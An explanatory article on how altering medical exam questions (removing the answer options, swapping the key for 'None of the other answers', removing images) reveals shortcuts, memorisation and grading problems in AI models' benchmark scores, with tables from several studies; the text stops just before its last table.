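# How changing the options, text or images of medical exam questions exposes shortcuts in AI performance

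## Medical exam questions as AI tests, and what altering them can show

Researchers usually measure the medical ability of AI models with multiple-choice questions written for doctors and medical students. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, and many now accept images too. The best of them answer more than nine in ten questions correctly on one of the most widely used sets, but that score doesn't show how they reached their answers. To learn more, researchers make deliberate changes to the questions, usually called perturbations. They delete or shuffle the options, edit the patient's history or remove the X-ray, then see how this affects the answers.

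### The parts of a question

A licensing question is often a long paragraph. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, give the example of a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days and has just come back from a trip on which he had unprotected sex. His urine contains white blood cells but a culture of it is negative, and the doctor finds no sores or rash. The last sentence asks for the most likely cause. All of this text is called the stem, and four options follow it: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium. Chlamydia is the key, the option the exam counts as correct, and the other three are distractors.

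The question is meant to be answered using the laboratory results. White cells in the urine with a negative culture suggest an organism that routine cultures miss, and the sexual history makes chlamydia the likely one. But a candidate who ignored the laboratory results could still eliminate options. Lupus is not an infection, and tuberculosis is a poor match for three days of symptoms. That leaves two sexually transmitted bacteria, one of which typically causes a sore, so the candidate would have at least an even chance of answering correctly.

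### The question sets and current scores

That example comes from MedQA, whose English part holds 12,723 questions from real and mock versions of the US licensing exam. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four options and a chance level (the accuracy expected from random guessing) of 25%. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, most of them short, covering 21 subjects. MedBullets has 308 patient cases in the style of the later stages of the US exam. Chen, Fang and colleagues gathered them from a study site's public posts for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) and made one version with four options and one with five.

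Other sets include images. The Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) pairs a picture with a brief case and five options. The Clinical Challenge of the medical journal *JAMA* gives a much longer account of a difficult real case, with four options. VQA-RAD consists of short questions about radiology images, with 451 questions in its test portion. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 image questions with five options each. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, selected these from 10,868 candidates. They removed questions that any one of several AI models answered correctly in every attempt, and questions that human test-takers found easy. They then had language models reword the rest, so that a model could not simply recognise them.

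The most recent scores on these sets come from three studies. Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, 2026) ran fourteen models on the text questions in September 2026. Hu, Tang and colleagues (*Sage-Med*, 2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The scores for the remaining image sets are older and come from Gu, Fu and colleagues (*The Illusion of Readiness*, 2025).

| Question set | Chance level | Score | Model | Source |
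|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25% | 94.7% | Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT-5.6 Luna | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| MedMCQA | 25% | 83.8% | Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT-5.6 Luna | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| MedBullets, four options | 25% | 91.9% | GPT-6.2 Sol | Hu and colleagues |
| MedBullets, five options | 20% | 90.6% | GPT-6.2 Sol | Hu and colleagues |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 88.2% | GPT-6.2 Sol | Hu and colleagues |
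| NEJM image cases | 20% | 80.9% | GPT-5 | Gu and colleagues |
| JAMA image cases | 25% | 86.6% | GPT-5 | Gu and colleagues |
| VQA-RAD | varies | 67.9% | GPT-5 | Gu and colleagues |

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so the last three rows probably understate what current models can do. Nananukul and Kejriwal use expert scores of 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA as the human comparison. The best models clearly beat the expert score on MedQA but fall short of the one on MedMCQA. The pass mark on MedQA is 60%.

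Strong models have had little room to improve on MedQA for some time. The best method that Jin and colleagues found in 2020 scored 36.7%. By 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 96%, which Zuo and colleagues cite as a reason for building a harder test. Small differences near the top mean little. The 95% confidence interval around a score of 94.7% runs from 93.3% to 95.8%, and four of the models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested have overlapping intervals. Grading also adds some noise. In early trials for *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that their grading program marked correct choices as wrong when a model wrote a paragraph instead of a letter, and they had to write a more lenient one.

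### Ways of reaching the key

A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without using the medical knowledge or evidence that the question's writers meant to test. Four sources of a correct answer are worth separating, although a single answer can draw on more than one.

Examiners hope that test-takers will answer by applying medical knowledge to the facts in the stem and the image. Test-takers can also use elimination, discarding options that look implausible and picking from what remains, as with lupus and tuberculosis above. This takes some knowledge too, and doctors rule out diseases every day. But doctors aren't given four candidate diagnoses for each patient, so a model that depends on the list may do worse without one.

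Statistical cues are patterns in the questions that happen to correlate with the correct answers. If a disease appeared mostly as the correct answer and seldom as a distractor, a model could score better by choosing it whenever it was listed. Zuo and colleagues warn about question sets that a program has generated from fixed templates, since a model can learn the template. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model might answer "pneumonia" without interpreting the X-ray, because a productive cough and fever often occur alongside that word in its training data. Cough and fever do make pneumonia more likely, so the inference would be ordinary medicine in a question without an image, but it is a shortcut in a question meant to test X-ray reading.

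A model may also remember the question itself. Jin and colleagues took their questions from freely accessible websites, and the other sets are public too, so any of them may be in a model's training data. This is called contamination. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

Those signs are hard to interpret. Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tested five models on MedXpertQA-MM and on 200 held-out questions of the same type. The models scored between 74% and 84% on the public set and between 61% and 65% on the held-out one. The gap could arise because the models were familiar with the public questions or because the held-out questions were harder, and nobody can tell these explanations apart without human scores on both sets.

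MedBullets raises the same problem. When it was new, GPT-4 scored 66.2% on its four-option version and 78.6% on MedQA, and Chen and colleagues attributed the gap to how recent the MedBullets questions were. But every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in 2026, years after the questions went online, also did worse on MedBullets, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. The difficulty of the questions probably explains a good part of the gap.

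### What a sound test-taker would do

Comparing results on two different question sets is therefore largely inconclusive. A perturbation changes one thing about a question and keeps the rest, which allows a tighter comparison, provided the experimenter knows in advance how a sound test-taker would respond to the change. A sound test-taker is someone who knows the medicine, reads everything on the page and uses nothing else.

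Some changes to a question should not affect this person's answer. Chlamydia is still the cause of the man's symptoms whether it is listed as option A or option D, and rewording the question should not matter if every fact is preserved. A model whose answers change after such edits may be relying on shortcuts.

Other changes should push accuracy down to chance. If a question shows a photograph of a rash and asks only for the diagnosis, a sound test-taker can't work out the answer once the photograph is removed. A high score is then a warning sign. Accuracy should be compared with the chance level, since a model can lose many points and still do suspiciously well. The test works only if the missing evidence was necessary. JAMA's long case descriptions may reveal the diagnosis in words, and a good score on the text alone would then be legitimate. Gu and colleagues dealt with this by selecting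 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Even so, a doctor who had to guess would favour common diseases over rare ones and might score slightly above chance, while a model that declines to guess can score below it.

A third group of changes should alter the correct answer. The experimenter leaves the text as it was but swaps the image for one that fits a distractor, which then becomes the correct answer. A model that still picks the old answer may have ignored the image, while one that picks another wrong option may have looked at the image and misread it.

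Some experiments do not fit this scheme neatly. Someone who knows the diagnosis should still get the question right if the experimenter removes the options and asks for a written answer, or replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers". But these changes also alter the form of the task, so it may not be equally hard.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure of a drop in score is the difference in percentage points. A model that falls from 80% to 60% after a change drops by 20 points, but its relative drop is 25%, because it has lost a quarter of its original score. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 20% also drops by 20 points, but its relative drop is 50%. Published papers sometimes confuse the two measures. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls a fall from 92.65% to 83.82% a "relative" drop of 8.82%, but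 that figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop is about 9.5%.

Neither measure accounts for guessing. A chance correction does this with the formula (a - c)/(1 - c), where a is the accuracy and c the chance level. The result is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for accuracy at chance level, and negative for anything lower. With five options, an accuracy of 80% becomes (0.80 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20) = 0.75, and an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.50, so the model in the example has lost a third of its performance above chance. The weaker model, which falls from 40% to 20%, goes from 0.25 to 0 and has lost all of its performance above chance.

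Correcting for guessing matters most when a change alters the number of options, because the chance level changes too. The correction is based on the assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 66.2% on MedBullets with four options and 60.7% with five. After correction, these scores become 0.55 and 0.51. If the assumption were accurate, the corrected scores would be the same, apart from some noise. The correction narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and the same happens with MedQA. A likely reason is that GPT-4 had partial knowledge on some questions, enough to choose well among four options, and that the extra distractor led it to a wrong answer.

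A drop in accuracy could also be due to chance. Because the same model answers the same questions before and after the change, the standard check is McNemar's test, which both Bedi and colleagues and Nananukul and Kejriwal use. The test uses only the questions whose result changed. Suppose accuracy on 100 questions falls from 85% to 75% because the model lost 15 questions it used to get right and gained 5 it used to get wrong. If the change made no difference, losses and gains should be about equally common, like heads and tails, and 20 coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 only about 4% of the time. The same drop could come from 25 losses and 15 gains, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 15% of the time. By the usual 5% threshold, only the first result is significant.

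### Why a drop does not prove a shortcut

A statistically significant result shows that altering the questions affected performance, but it doesn't show why, which is the central difficulty with this method. A change meant to block a shortcut can also make a question harder, ambiguous or impossible to answer, in which case even a test-taker who reasons soundly would lose points.

An edited MedQA question in *Green Shielding* (2026) shows how easily an edit can remove the evidence needed for a diagnosis. The original describes a 66-year-old man with fatigue and an enlarged spleen. His white cell count is very high, and his blood smear contains immature cells with pink, needle-shaped inclusions, a classic sign of acute myeloid leukaemia. The edit removes the vital signs and test results, leaving fatigue and an enlarged spleen, which fit many diseases. If a model then misses the original diagnosis,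 its answer is appropriate to the remaining information, and an experimenter who expected a stable answer would wrongly count the error as brittleness.

Expert review catches some of these cases. Bedi and colleagues altered 100 MedQA questions and kept only 68 after a clinician checked whether each still had the intended correct answer. In studies that skip this step, the results may partly reflect questions broken by the alterations.

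The original questions are not always sound either. Out of 3,076 questions across four sets, Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 that all twelve models in their main comparison missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the 107, and it judged the official key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65. No clinician has ruled on them, and models that learned from the same websites can share a mistake, so the errors are suspected, not proven. Still, a wrong key would reverse the logic of a perturbation test, because a model that memorised the question would score the point while one that reasoned well would lose it.

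Giving both versions to human test-takers is the most direct way to check whether the changes made the questions harder. If doctors lose ten points on the altered questions, a ten-point drop in a model's score is not evidence of a shortcut. If only the model's score falls, added difficulty is a much less convincing explanation, though the unfamiliar format could still be the cause.

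## Removing the answer options

Deleting the options brings an exam question closer to a doctor's work, because the model has to write its own answer. Accuracy usually falls in this open-ended format, by as little as 2 points in one experiment and almost 40 in another. The size of the fall depends on the model, which questions the experimenters chose, and how they graded the answers.

### The procedure

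In the MedQA example of the man with pain on urination, a model that isn't shown the options has to name the cause from the history alone. It might write "chlamydia", "chlamydial urethritis" or "nongonococcal urethritis". A program can't grade these answers by comparing option letters, so most researchers use a second language model as a judge. The judge is given the question, the answer key and the written answer, and decides whether the last two mean the same thing.

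The first two answers are easy to accept. "Nongonococcal urethritis" means inflammation of the urethra not caused by gonorrhoea. This is correct but doesn't name the organism, so a strict judge would reject it. Yet a model that gave this answer would almost certainly have picked chlamydia from the list.

Exam questions often end with wording such as "Which of the following is the most likely cause?", which reads oddly once the options are removed. Some researchers rewrite this sentence, some leave it unchanged, and some discard questions that don't make sense without their options.

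### Results for twelve models

Nananukul and Kejriwal put 2,576 questions to twelve models in both formats. The questions came from MedQA (1,273), MedMCQA (1,000) and the four-option version of MedBullets (303). The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the models tested. It received the wording of the correct answer but not its letter.

Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop of 31.3 points before rounding. All twelve models did significantly worse by McNemar's test. Accuracy fell by a mean of 35.6 points on MedMCQA, 28.7 on MedQA and 28.4 on MedBullets.

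| Model | With options | Without options | Fall (points) | Fall after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 20.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 25.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 22.8 |
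| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 20.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 20.3 |
| Mean | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 25.5 |

The ranking changed less than the scores. The top four models kept their order, although MedGemma 27B dropped from fifth to eighth. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which tested 23 models on hospital discharge summaries, found a similar pattern. Multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy on questions about the summaries' content had a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Multiple-choice scores may therefore rank models fairly well, even if they poorly predict how often a model would be right without answer options.

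### Lucky guesses

Without options, a blind guess is almost never right, so part of the drop is the loss of lucky guesses. Correcting the mean score for chance gives (0.823 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.764, so blind guessing accounts for about 6 points of the 31-point drop.

Guessing raises the scores of weak models more, because they have more questions to guess on. Without the options, Llama 3.1 8B lost 32.6 points and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 23.9, which makes Llama look far more dependent on the options. After correcting for guessing, the drops are nearly equal, at 20.3 and 20.5 points.

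The correction removes only blind guesses, not guesses made after ruling out some options. If models could always rule out two of the three wrong options when they didn't know the answer, the chance level would be 50% and the corrected score would be 64.6%. Guessing would then account for almost 18 of the 31 points.

For guessing to explain the whole fall, the models would have to guess correctly on about 64% of the questions they failed to answer without the options. This assumes that seeing the options never made a model miss a question it could answer unaided. A rate that high would mean the models had a good deal of relevant knowledge on those questions, but not enough to write an answer that the judge accepted.

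### Recognition and cueing

Models probably recalled some of that knowledge because the correct answer was among the options. A model may associate white cells and a negative culture with chlamydia, but not strongly enough to produce the name itself. Medical educators call this effect cueing in human exams, where an option reminds candidates of an answer they would not have thought of. Cueing can also mislead a candidate who would have written the right diagnosis into choosing an attractive distractor.

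Harmful cueing may especially affect small models. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on an open-ended version and several multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Large models usually did better with options. Small models often scored higher when they wrote their own answers than on the altered multiple-choice versions, and the researchers think the distractors hurt their performance. This conflicts with the table above, where even the smallest models lost more than 27 points without options. Differences in question selection and grading may partly explain the conflict.

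Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret the drop in accuracy as a sign that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options, either by eliminating wrong answers or by recognizing the right one. Their experiment can't separate these two skills, because deleting the options prevents both. Both also draw on medical knowledge, so the result raises doubt about whether a model could use that knowledge without a list of possible answers.

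### Questions that need their options

Part of the fall comes from the questions rather than the models, because some can't be answered properly without the list. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step for removing such questions, and their examples confirm that some stayed in. One is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" The key is CRISPR, and a model that wrote "CRISPR-Cas9" was marked correct. A model that named TALENs, another gene-editing tool, would also have been correct but wouldn't have matched the key. Another question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, and many different statements would be true.

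MedMCQA has many questions like this. Warner and colleagues reviewed a sample and found one that consists of the words "Concentration of tropicamide" followed by four numbers. Tropicamide is an eye drop, but they could not work out what the question meant even with the options.

Cocchieri and colleagues tried to filter these questions out. They had the language model GPT-4.1 decide whether each question could be answered without its options and, if so, rewrite its last sentence. This removed only 14 of 1,273 MedQA questions, but about 1,200 of 4,183 (28%) from MedMCQA. If the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions were unanswerable without options, and the models missed every one of them, that would explain about 8 points of the overall fall in accuracy. It would explain almost none of the 28.7-point fall on MedQA.

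GPT-4.1 may have accepted too many questions, though. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) excludes any stem that contains "which of the following" or "EXCEPT", or that asks which option "best explains" something. A licensing exam would lose a large share of its questions under those rules. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) filtered MMLU-Pro, a general question collection, and kept 7,130 of 12,032 questions (59%). There is no agreed line between a question that needs its options and one that is merely harder without them. "What is the next step in management?" makes sense without options, but it often has several defensible answers, and the test-taker can see from the options which kind of step the examiner had in mind.

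Questions that ask only for a diagnosis avoid much of this problem. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 such questions, revealing each case in stages. Mean accuracy fell by about 20 points, from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without. The fall on MedMCQA was only 14.1 points, the smallest of the five question sets, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal found their largest fall of three on MedMCQA. Two models, MedGemma 27B and GPT-OSS 20B, took part in both studies. MedGemma 27B lost far less in the diagnosis study on both MedMCQA and MedQA, so its smaller loss on MedMCQA can't be attributed to the type of question. GPT-OSS 20B lost 34.3 points on Nananukul and Kejriwal's general sample of MedMCQA and 23.1 on the MedMCQA diagnosis questions. On MedQA it lost slightly more in the diagnosis study, so its losses there were not smaller across the board. Questions that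 depend on their options are a likely reason for its extra loss on the general MedMCQA sample.

They can't be the only reason scores fell elsewhere. Fang and colleagues also used 100 skin cases from public teaching materials, all diagnosis questions, and the mean score dropped from 79.7% to 44.3% without the options. Many skin diseases have similar written descriptions, so a short list of candidates may be especially helpful.

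### Strict and lenient grading

If the judge rejects answers that a doctor would accept, the fall looks larger than it is. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that their judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the key word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a distractor, but these cases are easy to judge. They also hired a veterinarian with training in pathology and pharmacology to review 50 verdicts, half acceptances and half rejections. The reviewer agreed with 49 and called the other borderline, because the model had written "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in both strands.

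The 25 rejections matter most, and the reviewer upheld them all. But finding no errors in 25 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. Since the judge rejected roughly half of all answers, wrongful rejections could account for 5 or 6 points of the fall. The reviewer also saw each verdict and the judge's reason before rating it, which may have encouraged agreement.

Other judges have been too lenient. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade answers that simple matching couldn't settle. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of its decisions and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, though it rarely missed a valid one. The study's true open-ended accuracy is therefore probably below 57%, and the drop is probably larger than 20 points.

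*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of an AI judge with doctors. Six medical experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded answers from four other models. Of 743 answers, the experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270. Agreement between the experts and the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.649, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed much better among themselves, at 0.921 on a related measure, after the researchers excluded one outlier.

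A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The judge tended to check for overlap with the key and miss mistakes elsewhere in the answer, such as invented medical terms. Sometimes a model had answered a reasonable reading of the question other than the one the original options implied. This happened even though Lasik and colleagues had kept only questions they thought could stand alone. The experts still excluded 167 of the 1,200 items as unclear or outdated.

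Some medical schools set very-short-answer questions, in which candidates type a few words and a computer compares them with a list of acceptable answers. Examiners can add valid answers that aren't on the list. Most of the AI studies compare each answer with a single key. Cocchieri and colleagues came closer to the examiners' method by asking a second judge whether an answer that matched none of the options was still correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the second judge's decisions and found 81% fully right and another 7% partly acceptable. Even with this more lenient grading, large models usually scored lower without options.

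### Why the medical models fell furthest

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, performance fell most for MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, which Google developed specifically for medicine. The researchers suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the answer options, which would be worrying because hospitals might prefer such models.

Another possible explanation is that some models may have reasoned much less without the options. The study's cost records list how many tokens, or fragments of words, each model read and wrote in each format. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without. Those 180 tokens include the question as well as the answer, which leaves room for very little reasoning. MedGemma 4B shows the same pattern, as does Qwen 3.5 9B, the general-purpose model with the third-largest fall, which went from about 5,700 tokens to 530.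 Each of the three used around 90% fewer tokens per question in the open-ended format, while the other nine models used 25% to 77% fewer. After the correction for guessing, these three lost between 31 and 33 points, and no other model lost more than 26.

The token counts are only a rough guide because they include the prompts and because the multiple-choice total also covers 500 questions from a fourth set that wasn't part of the open-ended test. But they make it doubtful that the options were the only thing that changed. A model that works through a case in one format and answers immediately in the other will do worse in the second for that reason alone.

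Fang and colleagues' results also count against the idea that medical training is to blame. Of the seven models they tested on MedQA cases, MedGemma 27B and a newer version of MedGemma 4B had the smallest falls. MedGemma 27B lost 11.1 points, falling from 75.3% to 64.2%, and MedGemma 4B lost 10.5. Two other medical models, both from the Med42 family, lost 17.7 and 22.3 points, well within the range of the general-purpose models. MedGemma 27B's score without options was also higher than the 56.1% it scored on MedQA for Nananukul and Kejriwal, although the questions and the judges were different.

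### How people do without the options

People also score lower without answer options. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of open-ended questions that each have a multiple-choice version. *Scientific Reports* published the work in November 2025 as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored on average 39.43 points lower on the open-ended questions, compared with 22.29 points lower for human test-takers.

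So the human fall was more than half the size of the models' fall. People also benefit from lucky guesses, cueing and elimination, and do worse when a question is vague without its answer options. Their result gives a rough idea of how much the change of format lowers the score of a test-taker who isn't a language model. The rest of the models' fall, about 17 points, is harder to attribute to the format alone.

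A group that starts from a lower score has fewer points to lose, so a proper comparison of the two falls would need both groups' starting accuracies and a correction for guessing in each. The three models are also old, and newer ones may lose less, as GPT-5.6 Luna did on different questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test people, but if people also lost about 22 points on the same questions, the models' fall would be about 9 points larger.

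*MedRoundsQA* (2026) is another comparison with humans, but it doesn't use multiple-choice questions. Resident physicians and models questioned the same simulated patient for up to 20 turns and then gave a diagnosis. On 60 difficult cases, the residents were right 48% of the time, nearly twice the models' rate. However, the residents may have done better because they asked better questions, and the result is only weak evidence of how much a list of options would have helped either group.

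### Studies with small falls

Some models have done nearly as well without options. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, used 162 cases from the professional medicine part of MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question. DeepSeek R1 got 140 right (86.4%) with options and 131 (80.9%) without. Gemini 3 Pro got 147 right (90.7%) with options and 144 (88.9%) without.

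Several features of this study make the comparison fairer to the models and should keep the fall in scores small when the options are removed. With ten options, lucky guesses add only a point or two to the multiple-choice score. Practising clinicians graded the written answers and accepted clear synonyms. The prompts asked for an explanation in both formats, so neither model had to answer without reasoning.

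The test setup may also have raised the models' scores. The researchers ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and asked for references. The open-ended answers cited about 19 sources per case for DeepSeek R1 and 22 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the models could search the web, they may have looked up the disease or found the question, which is public. The result shows that accuracy doesn't have to fall sharply when the options are removed, but not how much these models would have recalled on their own.

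In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, also report high diagnostic accuracy. They tested 21 models on 29 cases, adding examination findings and test results step by step. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. Medical students graded the responses, which suggests that the models wrote them freely, but the announcement doesn't describe the answer format. The cases had already been published, so some may have been in the training data.

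The same models did badly at an earlier stage, the differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They failed to give an appropriate list more than 80% of the time. The options in a multiple-choice question supply a short version of that list.

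## Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers"

An experimenter can keep the wrong options and replace the correct one with "None of the other answers" (usually shortened to NOTA), which then becomes the correct choice. The question is still multiple-choice, so a program can grade it by letter and no judge has to interpret a written answer. In the best-known medical study of this kind, six models' scores fell by between 9 and 38 points.

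### What the substitution changes

Bedi and colleagues illustrate the method with a MedQA question whose correct answer is "Reassurance", meaning that the doctor only needs to reassure the patient. The altered version replaces "Reassurance" with "None of the other answers" and changes nothing else.

A test-taker who reads the stem and concludes that the patient only needs reassuring will find that answer missing and choose "None of the other answers". But many test-takers compare the options and pick the one that fits best, which is sensible when the exam guarantees that one of them is right. After the substitution, this approach can lead them to pick one of the remaining options, all of which are wrong.

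If NOTA replaced chlamydia in the question about the man with pain on urination, the other options would be lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Syphilis, the only sexually transmitted disease left, would easily be the best match of the three. To reject it, a test-taker would have to notice that the man has no sore and know that syphilis doesn't usually make urination painful.

A test-taker can choose a familiar answer just because it looks better than the other options, but to reach NOTA by elimination they must reject each of the others. Suppose they have a 90% chance of rejecting any one distractor, independently of the others. Their chance of rejecting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. So someone with decent knowledge could lose many points without having relied on memorised answers.

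### From Med-HALT to "None of the others"

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues with first making this substitution throughout MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. *Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) applied it to medicine to measure hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. It replaced the correct answer with NOTA in 18,866 questions from Indian, Spanish, Taiwanese and US exams. Llama-2 70B chose NOTA 77.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 27.6%.

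These scores are hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues didn't report how the models did on the original questions, so nobody can calculate any drop. NOTA was also correct every time, which raises the score of any model that tends to choose it. Llama-2 7B, a far smaller model, scored 69.5%, yet it scored below 1% on another Med-HALT task, in which models assessed a suggested answer to an exam question. The chat version of Llama-2 70B scored only 15.0% on the NOTA test, although about a quarter of its replies were in a format that the grading program couldn't read. Medical knowledge is unlikely to vary this much between two versions of one model.

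In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2024) at the Mayo Clinic used 100 questions about the physics of radiotherapy, before and after replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". Five models averaged above 80% on the original questions and did much worse on the changed ones. The team then asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering and to work step by step. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the calculation questions from 24% to 68%, so it evidently had the information needed to answer many of the questions it had missed. The same instruction changed the overall scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview by only about 1 point.

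Bedi and colleagues took their exact wording from *None of the Others*, by Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), who reasoned that "None of the other answers" has no connection in words or meaning with the question, so a model can't reach it by recalling what usually goes with the stem. They tested models on 13,346 MMLU questions and on 950 questions from a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been public. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of the original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. On MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, fell only from 89% to 65%.

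Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger fall on MMLU as a sign that models had memorised the public questions. But the private exam covers different subjects, and some of its questions have only three options, which leaves just two to reject. The researchers also report larger falls in each exam's original language than in translation, as would be expected if models had memorised the questions. But their averages show slightly larger falls in translation. On MMLU, the fall was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the private exam it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

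Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" (NOTA) stops a model from repeating a memorised answer, but memorisation could still help it. A model that had memorised "Reassurance" as the answer to a particular question might choose NOTA because "Reassurance" was missing.

### Six models on 68 questions

Bedi and colleagues at Stanford published their study in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025. They asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of the 68 MedQA questions that had passed their clinician's review.

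| Model | Original | With NOTA | Fall (points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% (63 of 68) | 83.8% (57) | 8.8 | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% (65) | 79.4% (54) | 16.2 | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% (60) | 61.8% (42) | 26.5 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% (63) | 58.8% (40) | 33.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% (58) | 48.5% (33) | 36.8 | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% (55) | 42.6% (29) | 38.2 | 47.3% |

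Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The figures here come from the published table because the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o are mixed up in the paper's text.

Bedi and colleagues say that even the two best models declined significantly, but they report no P values. DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer questions right, and whether that drop is significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.031 if six answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, but p = 0.070, above the usual 5% threshold, if seven were lost and one gained. DeepSeek-R1 had missed only five of the original questions, so at most it lost eleven and gained five, which gives p = 0.21. The other five declines are large enough to be significant whatever the mix of gains and losses.

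The published confidence intervals don't settle the matter. Bedi and colleagues write in their methods that they used bootstrapping (recalculating the fall on many random resamples of the questions), but in a note under the table they attribute the intervals to McNemar's test. Every printed bound is also a multiple of 1/74. DeepSeek-R1's interval, for example, runs from 2.70 to 18.92 percentage points, or 2/74 to 14/74. Resampling 68 questions should give multiples of 1/68. The intervals may come from an earlier, 74-question version of the test set.

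These problems affect the precision of the results more than their direction, since four of the six models answered at least 18 fewer of the 68 questions correctly. It is harder to tell what caused the drops. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should be unaffected because both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so they interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching. This would follow if the substitution changed only how familiar the correct answer looked. But the substitution also introduces an option that models may avoid for other reasons, and it can leave a question without a clear answer.

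### A larger repeat

The closest repeat, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It tested 17 models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and JAMA's Clinical Challenge, using 1,200 questions from each set for most models and 400 for the two from OpenAI. It instructed models to choose "None of the Above" if they had ruled out everything else. The table gives results for models that answered without writing out their reasoning. The chance level was 20% for the MedQA questions, which had four distractors, and 25% for the JAMA questions, which had three.

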